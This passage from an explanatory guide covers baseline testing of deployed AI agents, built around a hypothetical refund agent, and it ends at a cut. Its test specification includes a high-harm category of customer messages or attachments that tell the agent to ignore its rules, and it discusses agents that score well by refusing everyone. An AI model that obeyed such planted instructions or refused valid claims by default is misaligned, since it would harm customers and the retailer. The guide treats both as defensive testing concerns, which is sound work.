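# Baseline Tests and Benchmarks for Deployed AI Agents

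## What a deployed agent is and why it needs baseline tests

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) connected to software that lets it take many steps, use tools and change things outside the conversation. A shop's chatbot can explain the returns policy, while an agent can look up the order, check who is asking and issue the refund. An agent is deployed once an organisation puts it to work on real cases. Customer service was the most common main use, chosen by 26.5% of respondents, in *State of Agent Engineering*, a late-2025 survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents.

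A baseline is a recorded reference that an organisation compares results against, such as the performance of its human staff or the scores of the agent's previous version. Baseline tests show how an agent behaves before release and whether its behaviour has changed since. Trying the agent out by hand is a poor substitute because a model's output varies between runs, so a request that succeeds once can fail the next time even if nothing has changed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that when teams have no tests, users complain that the agent feels worse after an update and the engineers cannot tell a real decline from chance.

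### One refund request, step by step

A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to handle 10,000 refund requests a week. The agent must verify the customer's identity before paying a refund, and it may pay up to $200 at a time. If it mishandles one request in a hundred, it makes 100 errors a week, and the retailer would lose $20,000 if every error were a wrong payment of $200.

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for $48 back. The message goes first to the scaffold, which many engineers call the harness. This is the software around the model, made up of prompts, tool connections, memory, and rules for when to continue or stop. The scaffold combines the message with the refund policy and a list of available tools, and passes the resulting text to the model. The model proposes an identity check by writing a structured request that contains the customer's email address and order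 number. The check doesn't run until the scaffold confirms that the agent may use this tool. The scaffold then runs it and adds the response to the text for the next step. The model next proposes an order lookup, which returns the price and delivery date, and then proposes a $48 refund. The payment system moves the money, the model writes a confirmation to the customer, and the scaffold ends the run.

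*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes this loop formally. It writes an agent as *H*[*M*], a scaffold *H* applied to a model *M*. The scaffold has six functions: it turns raw feedback into text the model can use, selects the context, controls retries and stopping, carries out actions, updates memory, and enforces permissions and budgets. The paper also separates proposed actions from executed ones, which is important for testing. If the model proposes a $500 refund and the payment tool rejects it, the retailer loses nothing, but a $48 refund to an impostor may go through without any technical error.

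The trace is the full record of a run, including messages, tool calls, tool responses and any recorded reasoning. The outcome is the state of the world at the end of the run. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message says the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded or broke a rule. For the refund agent, a program can check the payment ledger for $48 sent to the right account. The grader also needs the trace, because a correct payment still breaks the retailer's rule if the identity check came afterwards or never took place, and only the trace shows the order of events.

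### Why the whole system is the thing to test

A score applies to the pair *H*[*M*], and the same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The retail tasks of τ-bench, in which a second model plays the customer, are closer to the refund agent's work. On those tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that switching only the scaffold moved one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence on its own, because each score came from 15 tasks run once, so the gap amounts to four tasks, and the noise from a single run was about two.

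Zhang and colleagues collected 52,168 runs on six benchmarks and found that the ranking of scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark. How much the scaffold matters also depends on the kind of work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks matched across scaffolds, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.151 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577).

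Companies encounter the same dependence when they replace only the model in a system. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reported an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had swapped the model in a live system during the past year, 55% said the new one performed as well or better. The other 45% said they either had to rework the application because performance dropped or went back to the old model.

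Permissions and data are also part of the system, and they are easy to leave out of a test. If the retailer's identity rule exists only in the prompt, a persuasive customer might get a payment without an identity check. If the payment tool itself rejects any request that lacks a verified identity, the same model with the same prompt cannot issue that payment. A test with a dummy payment tool that accepts every request would miss this difference. An outdated policy document will also cause wrong refunds, even if the model follows it perfectly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, therefore recommends reporting every score with the model version, the scaffold, the tool privileges, the retry and time limits, and the execution environment.

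### Public benchmarks, baseline suites and live monitoring

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed procedure for running and scoring them, which makes results comparable. A retailer can use a public benchmark such as τ-bench to help shortlist agents or models. But the shop in τ-bench is imaginary and has its own rules, so a high score does not show whether the agent will follow this retailer's policy in this retailer's software.

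An organisation needs its own baseline suite, a set of tests it keeps under version control and reruns whenever the agent or its setting changes. The suite checks whether the current version does its job, and does it at least as well as the last version did. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), a study from Meta, examines such a suite in daily use. The agent being tested answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. Internal analysts wrote the 519 test questions, an automated grader marks each answer pass or fail, and a full run takes about three hours. The study drew on 574 runs over 52 days, about eleven a day, while engineers kept changing the models, prompts and tools.

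Anthropic distinguishes capability tests from regression tests. Capability tests use tasks the agent still often fails, so they can show improvement. Regression tests use tasks the agent already handles and should pass nearly every time, so a drop in the score is a sign that something has broken. A capability task can move into the regression set once the agent passes it reliably.

Live monitoring tracks the agent's work with real customers, which the test suite does not cover. According to Ren and Ahn (2026) in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, it checks whether the agent is doing its job, not just whether it throws errors. Real cases include situations that no test author thought of, but they come without known correct answers. When the refund agent rejects a claim, the retailer may never find out that the claim was genuine. Monitoring can also reveal failures that task scores don't measure.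 *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that an agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its intended users. Monitoring can also help the organisation notice drift, a change over time in the agent's behaviour or setting that makes earlier test results less informative.

### What makes a test evidence

Testing is evidence-based if its results include a stated claim, tasks that represent the job, graders with known error, stated uncertainty, and a check against live outcomes.

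A claim about an agent's performance has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The agent handles refunds well" is consistent with almost any test result. A more specific claim is "The agent pays only people whose identity it has verified, and it settles at least 95% of valid requests correctly" (an invented target). A tester can check this by counting the payments made to unverified people and the share of valid requests settled correctly.

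How well the tasks represent the job depends on where they came from. Anthropic suggests that a team begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which is a good way to catch known faults. However, the pass rate on such a set does not estimate how often the agent succeeds on ordinary requests, because the set leaves most of them out. Individual tasks can also give misleading results, for instance when a grader requires a detail missing from the instructions.

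Graders make mistakes, and reports of test results should state how many. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a benchmark of administrative work in healthcare, a model judge graded 30.7% of the subtasks. To measure its accuracy, two people reviewed each of 60 submissions without seeing the judge's verdict. They agreed with the judge in 112 of the 120 reviews, or 93.3% (95% interval 87.4% to 97.1%), and human reviewers agreed with one another at the same rate. A judge with high average agreement can still miss errors where they do the most harm. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) examined the point in customer-service tasks when an agent commits a change, such as issuing a payment. Judges at the level of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, mostly missed errors at this point and passed the runs. Even the strongest judge missed more than half of those errors when it lacked the policy document.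 The paper advises against basing a release decision on an unvalidated judge score alone.

A limited number of tests leaves the agent's true success rate uncertain. Suppose the refund agent passes 190 of 200 test tasks, an invented result of 95%. If those tasks are a fair sample of the job, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 91% to 97%. At the retailer's invented volume, that means roughly 270 to 900 failed requests a week, while a manager who sees only "95%" would plan for 500. NIST, the US standards agency, sets out a fuller statistical framework for such estimates in AI 800-3, using data from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

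The last condition most directly exposes a bad test. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August survey of 140 self-selected VentureBeat readers and panel members. Of those whose organisations test before release, 61% knew of at least one agent or AI feature that had passed internal testing and then failed customers within the previous 12 months. The 61% is not a failure rate, because it leaves out how many releases passed and then worked. One such case in a year does not make a test worthless, but a pass still needs checking against what happens after release.

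### How organisations test agents in practice

Few deployed agents seem to go through testing of this kind. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, based on a survey of 306 practitioners and interviews with 20 teams between April and November 2025. Its main analysis covers only the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Of the 31 respondents who answered the question about evaluation methods, 74% (23 people) used human review, 52% used model judges and 42% used rule-based checks, with multiple answers allowed. Even if the sample were random, the 95% interval for human review would run from about 57% to 86%. The sample was not random, since many respondents probably came from the researchers' professional networks. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of prevalence.

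Human review in this study includes both experts who judge outputs during development and staff who approve an agent's actions in live use. Live approval is common, since 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. It would be impractical for the refund agent. If each case took three minutes (an invented figure), checking all 10,000 weekly requests would take 500 hours, the work of about a dozen full-time employees. The agent's operator would therefore have to rely more on tests before release and on checks of a sample afterwards.

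Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one built its benchmark from scratch with expert labels and four reused material such as logs and support tickets.

The teams gave practical reasons. Regulated fields offer little public data, and collecting and labelling data took months. Some agents differ so much from client to client that no single benchmark works for all of them. In other cases, it takes a long time to find out whether the agent succeeded. One team, whose agent helps with insurance approvals, learned of errors through later financial losses or delays for patients. The refund agent is easier to benchmark than most of these, because the retailer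 already has past requests and a ledger of every payment.

Only 39% of the surveyed teams had compared their agent with existing software or human workers, and 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed.

LangChain's survey, with 1,340 responses from November and December 2025, found somewhat more testing. Of the organisations surveyed, 52.4% ran tests on fixed sets of cases and 37.3% evaluated live performance. Human review (59.8%) was again more common than model judges (53.3%). About 89% had tools for observing what their agents do, so many organisations were recording behaviour that they did not systematically test. LangChain sells products for testing and observing agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so the figures may overstate how common these practices are in the wider economy. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*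 still described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

Newer surveys suggest that confidence in automated tests is limited and may be falling. In a survey of 157 enterprises that VentureBeat (2026) published in July, one in twenty fully trusted automated evaluation, and respondents most often cited its poor match with real-world outcomes as a weakness. Plumb reported that in August, 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some changes to go live on automated results alone or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. The two waves had different respondents, and August's included more final purchasing decision-makers, but the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

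## Turning the agent's job into a test specification

A test specification is a short document that records what a test is for, what it should measure and which cases it will include. The team writes the specification before building any tasks, because otherwise they are likely to test whatever is easiest to check.

Official guidance covers parts of this work, though most of it concerns models and chatbots. The closest to a guide for agents is a NIST draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), which applies to both language models and agents. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or independently evaluate AI systems. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear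 to have issued a final version by early December.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It does not cover building new tests, interpreting results or evaluating agents, and for agents it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other sources. Many of its practices still apply to agents, including its advice on deciding what to measure.

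The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives more practical help with choosing risks and collecting test cases. Its voluntary guidelines draw on tests by more than 30 companies. They deal mainly with applications that answer questions or summarise documents, and leave agents to future work. Computer Weekly reported that IMDA was developing separate guidelines for testing agents.

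### The decision and the claim

The specification starts with the decision that the results will inform. The retailer has to decide whether its refund agent may pay refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. If it were instead choosing between two models, it would want cases hard enough to separate them, and if it were checking an update, it would want the same cases as last time. The International Network advises evaluators to settle the test's purpose first because it affects every later choice, from the benchmarks to how they report scores.

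NIST starts from the same point in a second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. A commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights advises companies to ask whether they learned what they needed to know about the system in its intended use, and warns them against trying to show that it has "passed TEVV".

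The next step is to state the claim that the test should support. A better version of the earlier example is "The agent pays only people whose identity it has verified, and it handles at least 95% of all requests correctly, including those it should refuse." The earlier version, with its invented target of settling 95% of valid requests correctly, did not cover requests that the agent should refuse, so an agent that verified every customer and then paid whatever they asked for would have satisfied it.

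The claim also needs limits. The retailer might restrict it to one version of the model, scaffold and payment tool, and to English chat messages about online orders. If the retailer later allows requests in Spanish, the old results do not support that change.

### What the test should measure

The construct is the ability or behaviour that a test should measure. For the refund agent, it is "handling a refund request correctly", which is too broad to test until someone breaks it into parts. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, find the right order, apply the refund policy, make the payment and explain the decision. The International Network recommends measuring these parts separately, or at least making sure that one does not distort the result for another. If a customer mistypes an order number and the agent refuses the claim, a single fail mark for the whole task does not show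 whether the agent misread the policy or looked at the wrong order.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct. Specialists in educational testing distinguish two ways a test can fall short. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test leaves out part of the construct. If every case in the retailer's identity test involved an impostor, an agent that refused everybody would get a perfect score, although the retailer wants an agent that can tell impostors from customers. The test therefore also needs genuine customers, including some whose proof of identity is valid but unusual. IMDA recommends a similar check in its tests for data leaks and undesirable content, where an application can look safe because it refuses too much.

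The other problem is construct-irrelevant variance, which means that scores depend on something outside the construct. If the test database stores dates as day/month and the live one uses month/day, the agent may misread the delivery date in the test and reject valid claims. The score would then reflect a fault in the test environment.

A benchmark can also measure the construct directly or measure only something related to it, and the International Network advises evaluators to record which. A test that runs requests from the retailer's own customers against a copy of its systems measures the construct directly. τ-bench uses an imaginary shop and so measures something related, which means the retailer would need evidence that agents with high τ-bench scores also perform well on its own requests.

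Even a direct measure can be too narrow. Content coverage is how much of the job the tasks cover. IMDA divides it into breadth (the range of topics and unusual cases) and depth (the range of difficulty or severity of harm). It also recommends varying how people use the application, with direct and indirect questions and with experienced, inexperienced, honest and malicious users. A simple way to check coverage is to draw a grid with the types of request as rows and the parts of the construct as columns. An empty cell might show, for example, that no test covers how the agent explains a refusal.

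Cells can stay empty because they are hard to score automatically. The International Network warns that automation pushes evaluators towards constructs that are easy for a machine to score. A program can easily check a payment against the ledger, but not whether the agent misled a customer about the right to appeal. The team should therefore define the construct before deciding how to grade it.

The people who define the construct also affect which harms the test can find. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation, used the AI 800-2 draft to test whether language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending homes. NFHA concluded in its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations also signed, that the highest-stakes decisions came in defining what to measure and why. An evaluation that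 leaves out discrimination at that stage will not detect it, however carefully the team runs it. NFHA asked NIST to bring legal and compliance staff into the design and to recommend tests for different treatment of protected groups in high-stakes fields. Refunds matter less than housing, but the retailer can easily test for the same fault by submitting one claim several times and changing only the customer's name.

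### What the agent can do and what could go wrong

The harm an agent can do depends on its tools, so the specification lists every action the agent can take. The refund agent can look up an order, run an identity check, issue a refund, send a message, pass a case to staff, and close a case.

Some harms come from actions that look safe. Looking up an order changes nothing, but if the agent then reads the delivery address to an impostor, the retailer has leaked personal data. The agent can send a message promising a refund that the policy does not allow. Closing a case can deny a customer money that the retailer owes, and this may go unnoticed because no payment appears in the ledger.

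Combinations of actions need the same attention. The agent may pay up to $200 at a time, so it could settle a $450 claim with three payments of $150. Each payment is within the limit, and the payment tool would accept all three unless it also checks the total paid on the order. The retailer has to decide whether the limit applies to each payment or to each order, preferably while writing the specification rather than after finding such payments in its ledger.

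For each action, the team then estimates how severe and how likely the harm would be. IMDA's severity factors include who is affected, whether the application is public-facing and whether it connects to other systems. Its likelihood factors include how much people oversee the application, how much output it produces and how freely users can phrase their requests. The refund agent is high-risk on nearly all of these factors because it deals with the public, controls payments, handles 10,000 open-ended requests a week and works without staff approval.

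Some risks are easier to remove than to test. Singapore's separate guidance on managing agents has four parts, the first of which is assessing and bounding the risks, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). For example, if the retailer's payment tool can send money only to the card that paid for the order, a few tests of the tool can replace many tests of whether a thief could persuade the agent to send it to another account.

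### Required and forbidden conduct

The list of harms leads to a list of constraints, which are rules the agent must follow however it completes the task. For the refund agent, one constraint is that the identity check comes before any payment.

A constraint is useful in a test only if two people who read the same trace would agree on whether the agent broke it. "Take care with identity" is too vague for that, but "No payment request before a successful identity check in the same conversation" works because the trace shows both events and their order. Under this wording, an agent that requests a payment too early breaks the rule even if the tool blocks the request and the retailer loses no money. The same request might cause a loss if a later version of the tool lacked the block.

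The team should also write down what the agent must do when it cannot finish a case. If the specification contains only prohibitions, the agent's safest strategy is to do nothing. For each prohibition, the retailer can add the correct alternative, such as offering another way to prove identity or passing the case to staff.

Some constraints allow no failures in the test. IMDA calls these hard gates and reserves them for severe or irreversible harm and for limits set by regulation. One of its examples is Litmus, a service that tests applications for Singapore's government agencies with 1,600 prompts. By default, an application passes if 95% of its responses are safe, but a single failure in a high-stakes case requires investigation whatever the overall score. IMDA adds that an application with no failures on known cases may still fail on unusual ones. It also recommends setting thresholds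 before testing, so that nobody can change them to suit the results.

### Choosing cases from real work

The simplest way to represent the agent's job is to draw past requests at random. The retailer should draw from a full year, because a few weeks in spring would miss the returns that follow Christmas. It also needs an expert to decide the correct result for each request, since the staff who originally handled it may have made a mistake.

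A random sample contains few of the cases that could do the most harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that 9,000 of the 10,000 weekly requests are common types, 900 are rare but not especially dangerous, and 100 could cause serious harm, for instance because the sender is an impostor. A random sample of 300 requests would include about three of the dangerous ones.

Stratified sampling solves this problem. The team sorts all the requests into groups, called strata, so that each request belongs to exactly one, and then draws a chosen number at random from each. Here it might draw 100 from each stratum. The sample now contains far too many dangerous cases compared with real work, so the team has to weight the results to recover the overall success rate:

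*p* = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + *W*₃*p*₃

Here *p* is the estimated overall success rate, each *W* is a stratum's share of real requests, and the matching *p* is the agent's success rate in that stratum. Suppose the agent correctly handles 97 of the 100 common cases, 88 of the 100 rare ones and 70 of the 100 dangerous ones (these numbers are also invented). Adding these up gives 255 out of 300, or 85%, which understates how well the agent would do on real requests. The weighted estimate is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.09 × 0.88 + 0.01 × 0.70, or about 95.9%.

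The agent would therefore meet the 95% target while mishandling 30 of the 100 dangerous requests each week. The overall rate counts a payment to an impostor the same as a miscalculated refund for a kettle, so the team should always report the result for each stratum alongside the overall rate.

Drawing so many dangerous cases also makes the overall estimate less precise. In this example its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary between samples, is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a random sample of 300. The retailer may accept this because the dangerous cases matter more to its decision.

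The weights can be wrong because the retailer's records identify only the impostors it caught, and the others look like ordinary customers. If dangerous requests made up 3% of the total and common ones 88%, the same test results would give a similar overall rate, 95.4%, but the agent would mishandle 90 dangerous requests a week instead of 30. When a share is uncertain, the team should repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

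Stratified sampling also cannot reliably find faults that are rare within a stratum. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, and estimates that about 10,000 would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. That estimate is much too low. If the prompts are independent, 10,000 have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such failure, and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000. IMDA also advises supplementing fixed tests with red teaming, in which testers search for weaknesses.

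### When no usage records exist

Records usually exist of the work a new agent takes over, even though the agent has none of its own. The retailer can start with requests that its staff handled by email or chat. These may differ from what the agent will receive, because customers may write differently to a machine and fraudsters may try tricks that would not work on a person.

If there are no such records either, the team can start from the job itself. IMDA suggests listing the common ways people will use the application, then asking which risks apply to each. In its example, a medical chatbot summarises patients' histories and advises how urgently they need care. Inaccuracy is a risk in both uses, while bias is a particular concern in the second because the chatbot might recommend less care for some groups. For the refund agent, the team could write at least one test case for each clause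 of the refund policy and ask experienced staff which requests cause the most trouble.

IMDA also suggests using synthetic data to expand a small set of examples. A language model could turn 30 cases written by staff into 300 by changing the product, the dates and the customer's tone. This adds variety, but it does not add kinds of request that the staff forgot. Ten versions of one case are also likely to succeed or fail together, so the 300 cases provide less evidence than 300 independent ones would.

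Without records, the team has to guess the share of each type of request. The specification should label the weights based on these shares as assumptions, and the team should report results by stratum, with a range for the overall rate. The team can later measure the shares with a shadow run, in which the agent receives real cases but the scaffold records its actions without carrying them out.

### Using customer records lawfully

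Real requests make good test cases, but they contain personal data that customers gave the retailer for another purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes and requires companies to use no more than they need. These rules still apply if the retailer replaces names with codes but can link the codes back to people. The retailer's legal staff therefore need to approve copying any records into a test, especially if the agent sends text to an outside model provider.

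Free text is the hardest part to clean. A customer who returns a mattress may mention a back operation, and a photograph of a broken kettle may show a child or an address label. Automatic tools that search for names and card numbers would miss much of this.

One solution is to keep the structure of a case but replace the real customer with a fictional one. The team records the product, price, dates, reason for the claim and order of events, then rewrites the messages. It has to make the same changes in the test database, because the identity check will fail if the name in the message doesn't match the name on the order. The new messages should keep the spelling mistakes, omissions and anger of the originals, since a tidied request is easier to handle.

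The team can test for data leaks without real data by filling the test database with fictional addresses and checking whether the agent sends any of them to the wrong person. Traces from shadow runs and live use contain real data, so the specification should state who may read them and when the retailer will delete them.

### A specification for the refund agent

The one-page specification below takes the weekly total, the $200 limit and the identity rule from the hypothetical retailer's basic description. All its other figures are invented.

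- Decision: whether the agent may pay refunds of up to $200 without approval from staff.
- Claim: the agent pays only people whose identity it has verified, and it handles at least 95% of all requests correctly, including those it should refuse.
- Conditions: one fixed version of the model, scaffold, policy and tools; chat messages in English; online orders.
- Rules for every case: no payment request before a successful identity check; no order details for an unverified person; the same result for the same claim, whatever the customer's name.
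- Sample: 300 rewritten requests from the past year, with 100 from each stratum.

| Stratum | Case type | Requests a week | Test cases | Required conduct | Forbidden conduct | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Valid claim of up to $200 | 7,200 | 80 | Pay the exact amount due | Refuse the claim or pay a different amount | Serious |
| Common | Claim outside the refund policy | 1,800 | 20 | Refuse, give the reason and explain how to appeal | Pay or promise a refund | Serious |
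| Rare | Valid claim above $200 | 540 | 60 | Pass the case to staff | Split the refund into smaller payments | Serious |
| Rare | Missing or conflicting order data | 360 | 40 | Ask for the missing detail or pass the case to staff | Guess the price, date or amount already refunded | Serious |
| High-harm | Person who fails the identity check | 50 | 50 | Offer another way to prove identity | Pay or reveal order details | Critical |
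| High-harm | Request to send the money to a new account | 30 | 30 | Offer a refund to the original payment method | Pay into the new account | Critical |
| High-harm | Message or attachment with instructions to ignore the rules | 20 | 20 | Handle the claim under the normal rules | Follow the instructions | Critical |

A critical failure could send money or personal data to the wrong person, and the retailer treats it as a hard gate. Breaking either of the first two rules that apply to every case is also critical, even if the customer is genuine. A serious failure costs the customer or the retailer money that they can still recover, or involves the agent exceeding its authority. Passing a simple claim to staff is a minor failure in any row, because the customer waits longer but still gets the right result.

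## Choosing what the agent is compared with

In the invented test results from the last section, the refund agent handled an estimated 95.9% of requests correctly. This number alone is not enough for the retailer to decide whether to use the agent. The right comparison depends on the decision, and here it is with the retailer's staff. If the staff handle 99% of requests correctly, the agent would make the service worse, but if they handle 90% correctly, it would more than halve the failures.

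| Reference | Decision it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existing process | Whether to replace the current way of working | Whether staff with more time would do as well |
| Human workers in a test | Which cases to give to the agent and which to staff | How either would perform under normal pressure |
| Simple software | Whether the job needs an agent at all | Whether the agent is safe enough to use |
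| Previous version | Whether to release an update | Whether either version is good enough |
| Rival agent at equal cost | Which agent to buy or build | Whether any of the candidates is good enough |

### The process the agent would replace

The existing process includes the staff, their software, the backlog and the mistakes. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, advises evaluators to document precisely, before the AI system starts, what business as usual consists of. A retailer planning to use an agent for refunds would record how long a refund takes, what it costs, how often customers appeal and how often the decision is right. It would need to do this before the refund staff move to other work, because it can't observe them handling refunds afterwards.

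Organisations often know the time and cost of their current process but not its error rate. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers may complain when staff wrongly refuse a claim but have no reason to when staff wrongly pay one. A better method is to draw a sample of past requests, hide the original decisions and have two experienced reviewers decide each case independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The reviewers should see only what was known at the time, since a later fraud report from a bank, for example, would make the original decision look careless.

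Some public bodies already run such checks. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) covers unemployment insurance in Colorado, where quality teams review a random sample of decisions every quarter. Error rates in human casework can be high. Magesh and colleagues cite estimates of 20% to 40% for the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system and 44% for denials of food stamps.

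The retailer can reuse the 300 past requests in its specification. Suppose reviewers find that staff correctly handled 94 of the 100 common cases, 85 of the 100 rare ones and 80 of the 100 dangerous ones (invented figures). With the same weights as before, the staff's overall success rate is 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.09 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.80, or about 93.1%. The agent would reduce failures from about 695 a week to 408, but it would mishandle 30 dangerous requests a week, compared with 20 for staff. Because the sample has only 100 dangerous cases, the difference on dangerous requests could be due to chance.

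The records probably overstate how well staff handle dangerous requests, because uncaught impostors appear in them as ordinary customers. The audit can't correct this, but testing staff on prepared cases can.

If nobody has recorded the necessary data, the UK guidance recommends finding out what evaluators can collect retrospectively and changing existing monitoring to capture the rest. The retailer could have reviewers recheck 50 random decisions a week for two months before launch, which would give it about 400 rechecked decisions.

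### Why perfection is the wrong reference

When nobody has measured the staff's error rate, people tend to compare the agent with flawless performance, because the test report shows the agent's failures but not the staff's. If the retailer rejected the agent for failing 4% of requests, it would keep its current process, which fails 7%.

Matching the staff can also be the wrong standard. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which deals with accuracy under the EU's AI Act, argues that the appropriate accuracy can be lower than the existing procedure's, for instance when a medical system only supplements visits to a doctor. It can also be higher, because people may find an AI system's decisions harder to contest.

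The agent may also make different kinds of errors from staff. For legal work, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) recommends measuring how a tool's errors differ from typical human ones, and cites a concern that AI tools are "confidently wrong". A trick that fools the refund agent may work in thousands of conversations before anyone notices, whereas a fraudster who fools one employee may fail with the next. This is a good reason to keep the hard gate on payments to impostors, even though staff sometimes make such payments too.

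### Testing people under the same conditions

People may perform better in a test than in their normal work, which can change the conclusion about an AI system. Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits and for their former employers. Eight staff worked through historical claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others. Six reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing where each came from.

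The reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and the originals in 31%. There were only 90 comparisons, so this difference could be chance (p = 0.1). They also preferred what staff wrote without the tool during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%, with much stronger evidence (p = 0.001). The staff in the trial may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog to clear, or taken more care because researchers were watching. The trial found no clear difference in quality between staff with the tool and staff without it, and the average time saved was four seconds. An agency that compared the tool only with the original questions could have credited it with an improvement that staff achieved without it.

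Test conditions can also decide whether a model appears to beat people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 153 people answer questions about images under several viewing conditions. Accuracy was 66.9% when people saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the people who had 80 milliseconds, but only six beat those with unlimited time.

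The retailer therefore has to design its human baseline as carefully as the agent's test, starting with whom to recruit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits a comparison with people in general. The retailer should instead recruit people who handle refunds and choose them at random, since managers who pick volunteers may send their best staff.

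Training should match the question too. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts to design AI experiments and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This sets a demanding standard for a model that might surpass experts. But the best result tends to improve as more people attempt a task, and the retailer's customers don't always get the best employee. The retailer should use the average result of ordinary staff who have had their usual training and can consult the current refund policy.

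Staff and agent should have the same information, tools and authority. If the agent can look up a customer's earlier refunds, staff should be able to as well. The experts in *TasteVal* worked with the same coding agent and computing budget as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The retailer should likewise keep other AI tools out of a test of unaided staff. But if staff already use such tools at work, the existing-process baseline should include the tools.

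The time limit depends on the purpose. Three minutes a case (an invented figure) might show how staff perform on a busy day, and no limit would show what they can do without time pressure. When measuring how long people take, the retailer should include failed attempts, because it also pays for the time staff spend on cases they get wrong. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates the length of software tasks by human working time. It typically has about four attempts per task and combines only the times of the successful ones, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which suits a measure of task difficulty but not of staff costs.

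Pay affects how hard people try. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that its payment scheme gave contractors an incentive to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. On longer tasks, their success rate was often below 50%. A flat fee also encourages people to rush, though less strongly. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents obey websites' rules on data collection, paid people $9 for a task that took 20 to 40 minutes, so the fastest earned twice as much per hour as the slowest. The retailer's simplest solution is to run the test during paid working hours.

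There is no standard number of participants. *ScrapeBench* used 30 people in each of six conditions, at $360 per condition including platform fees. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about whether to follow a rule, break it or refer the case to someone else, had seven people judge each of 1,200 scenarios. The retailer could ask 12 employees to handle 75 of its 300 cases each, so that three people see every case. At three minutes a case, the 900 decisions would take 45 hours. They would provide less information than independent ones, because one careless employee would affect 75 of them. Nobody should receive a case that they handled originally.

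The staff and the agent must also have the same tasks and graders. Human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 percentage points when Kang and colleagues gave people the original two to five answer options instead of only two. Refund staff should therefore answer the same messages as the agent in a test copy of the retailer's software, rather than tick "pay" or "refuse" on a form. For both staff and agent, a program can use the software's log to check the order in which they verified identity and made payments. If a person grades the messages, the retailer should hide who or what wrote them.

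### How far people agree

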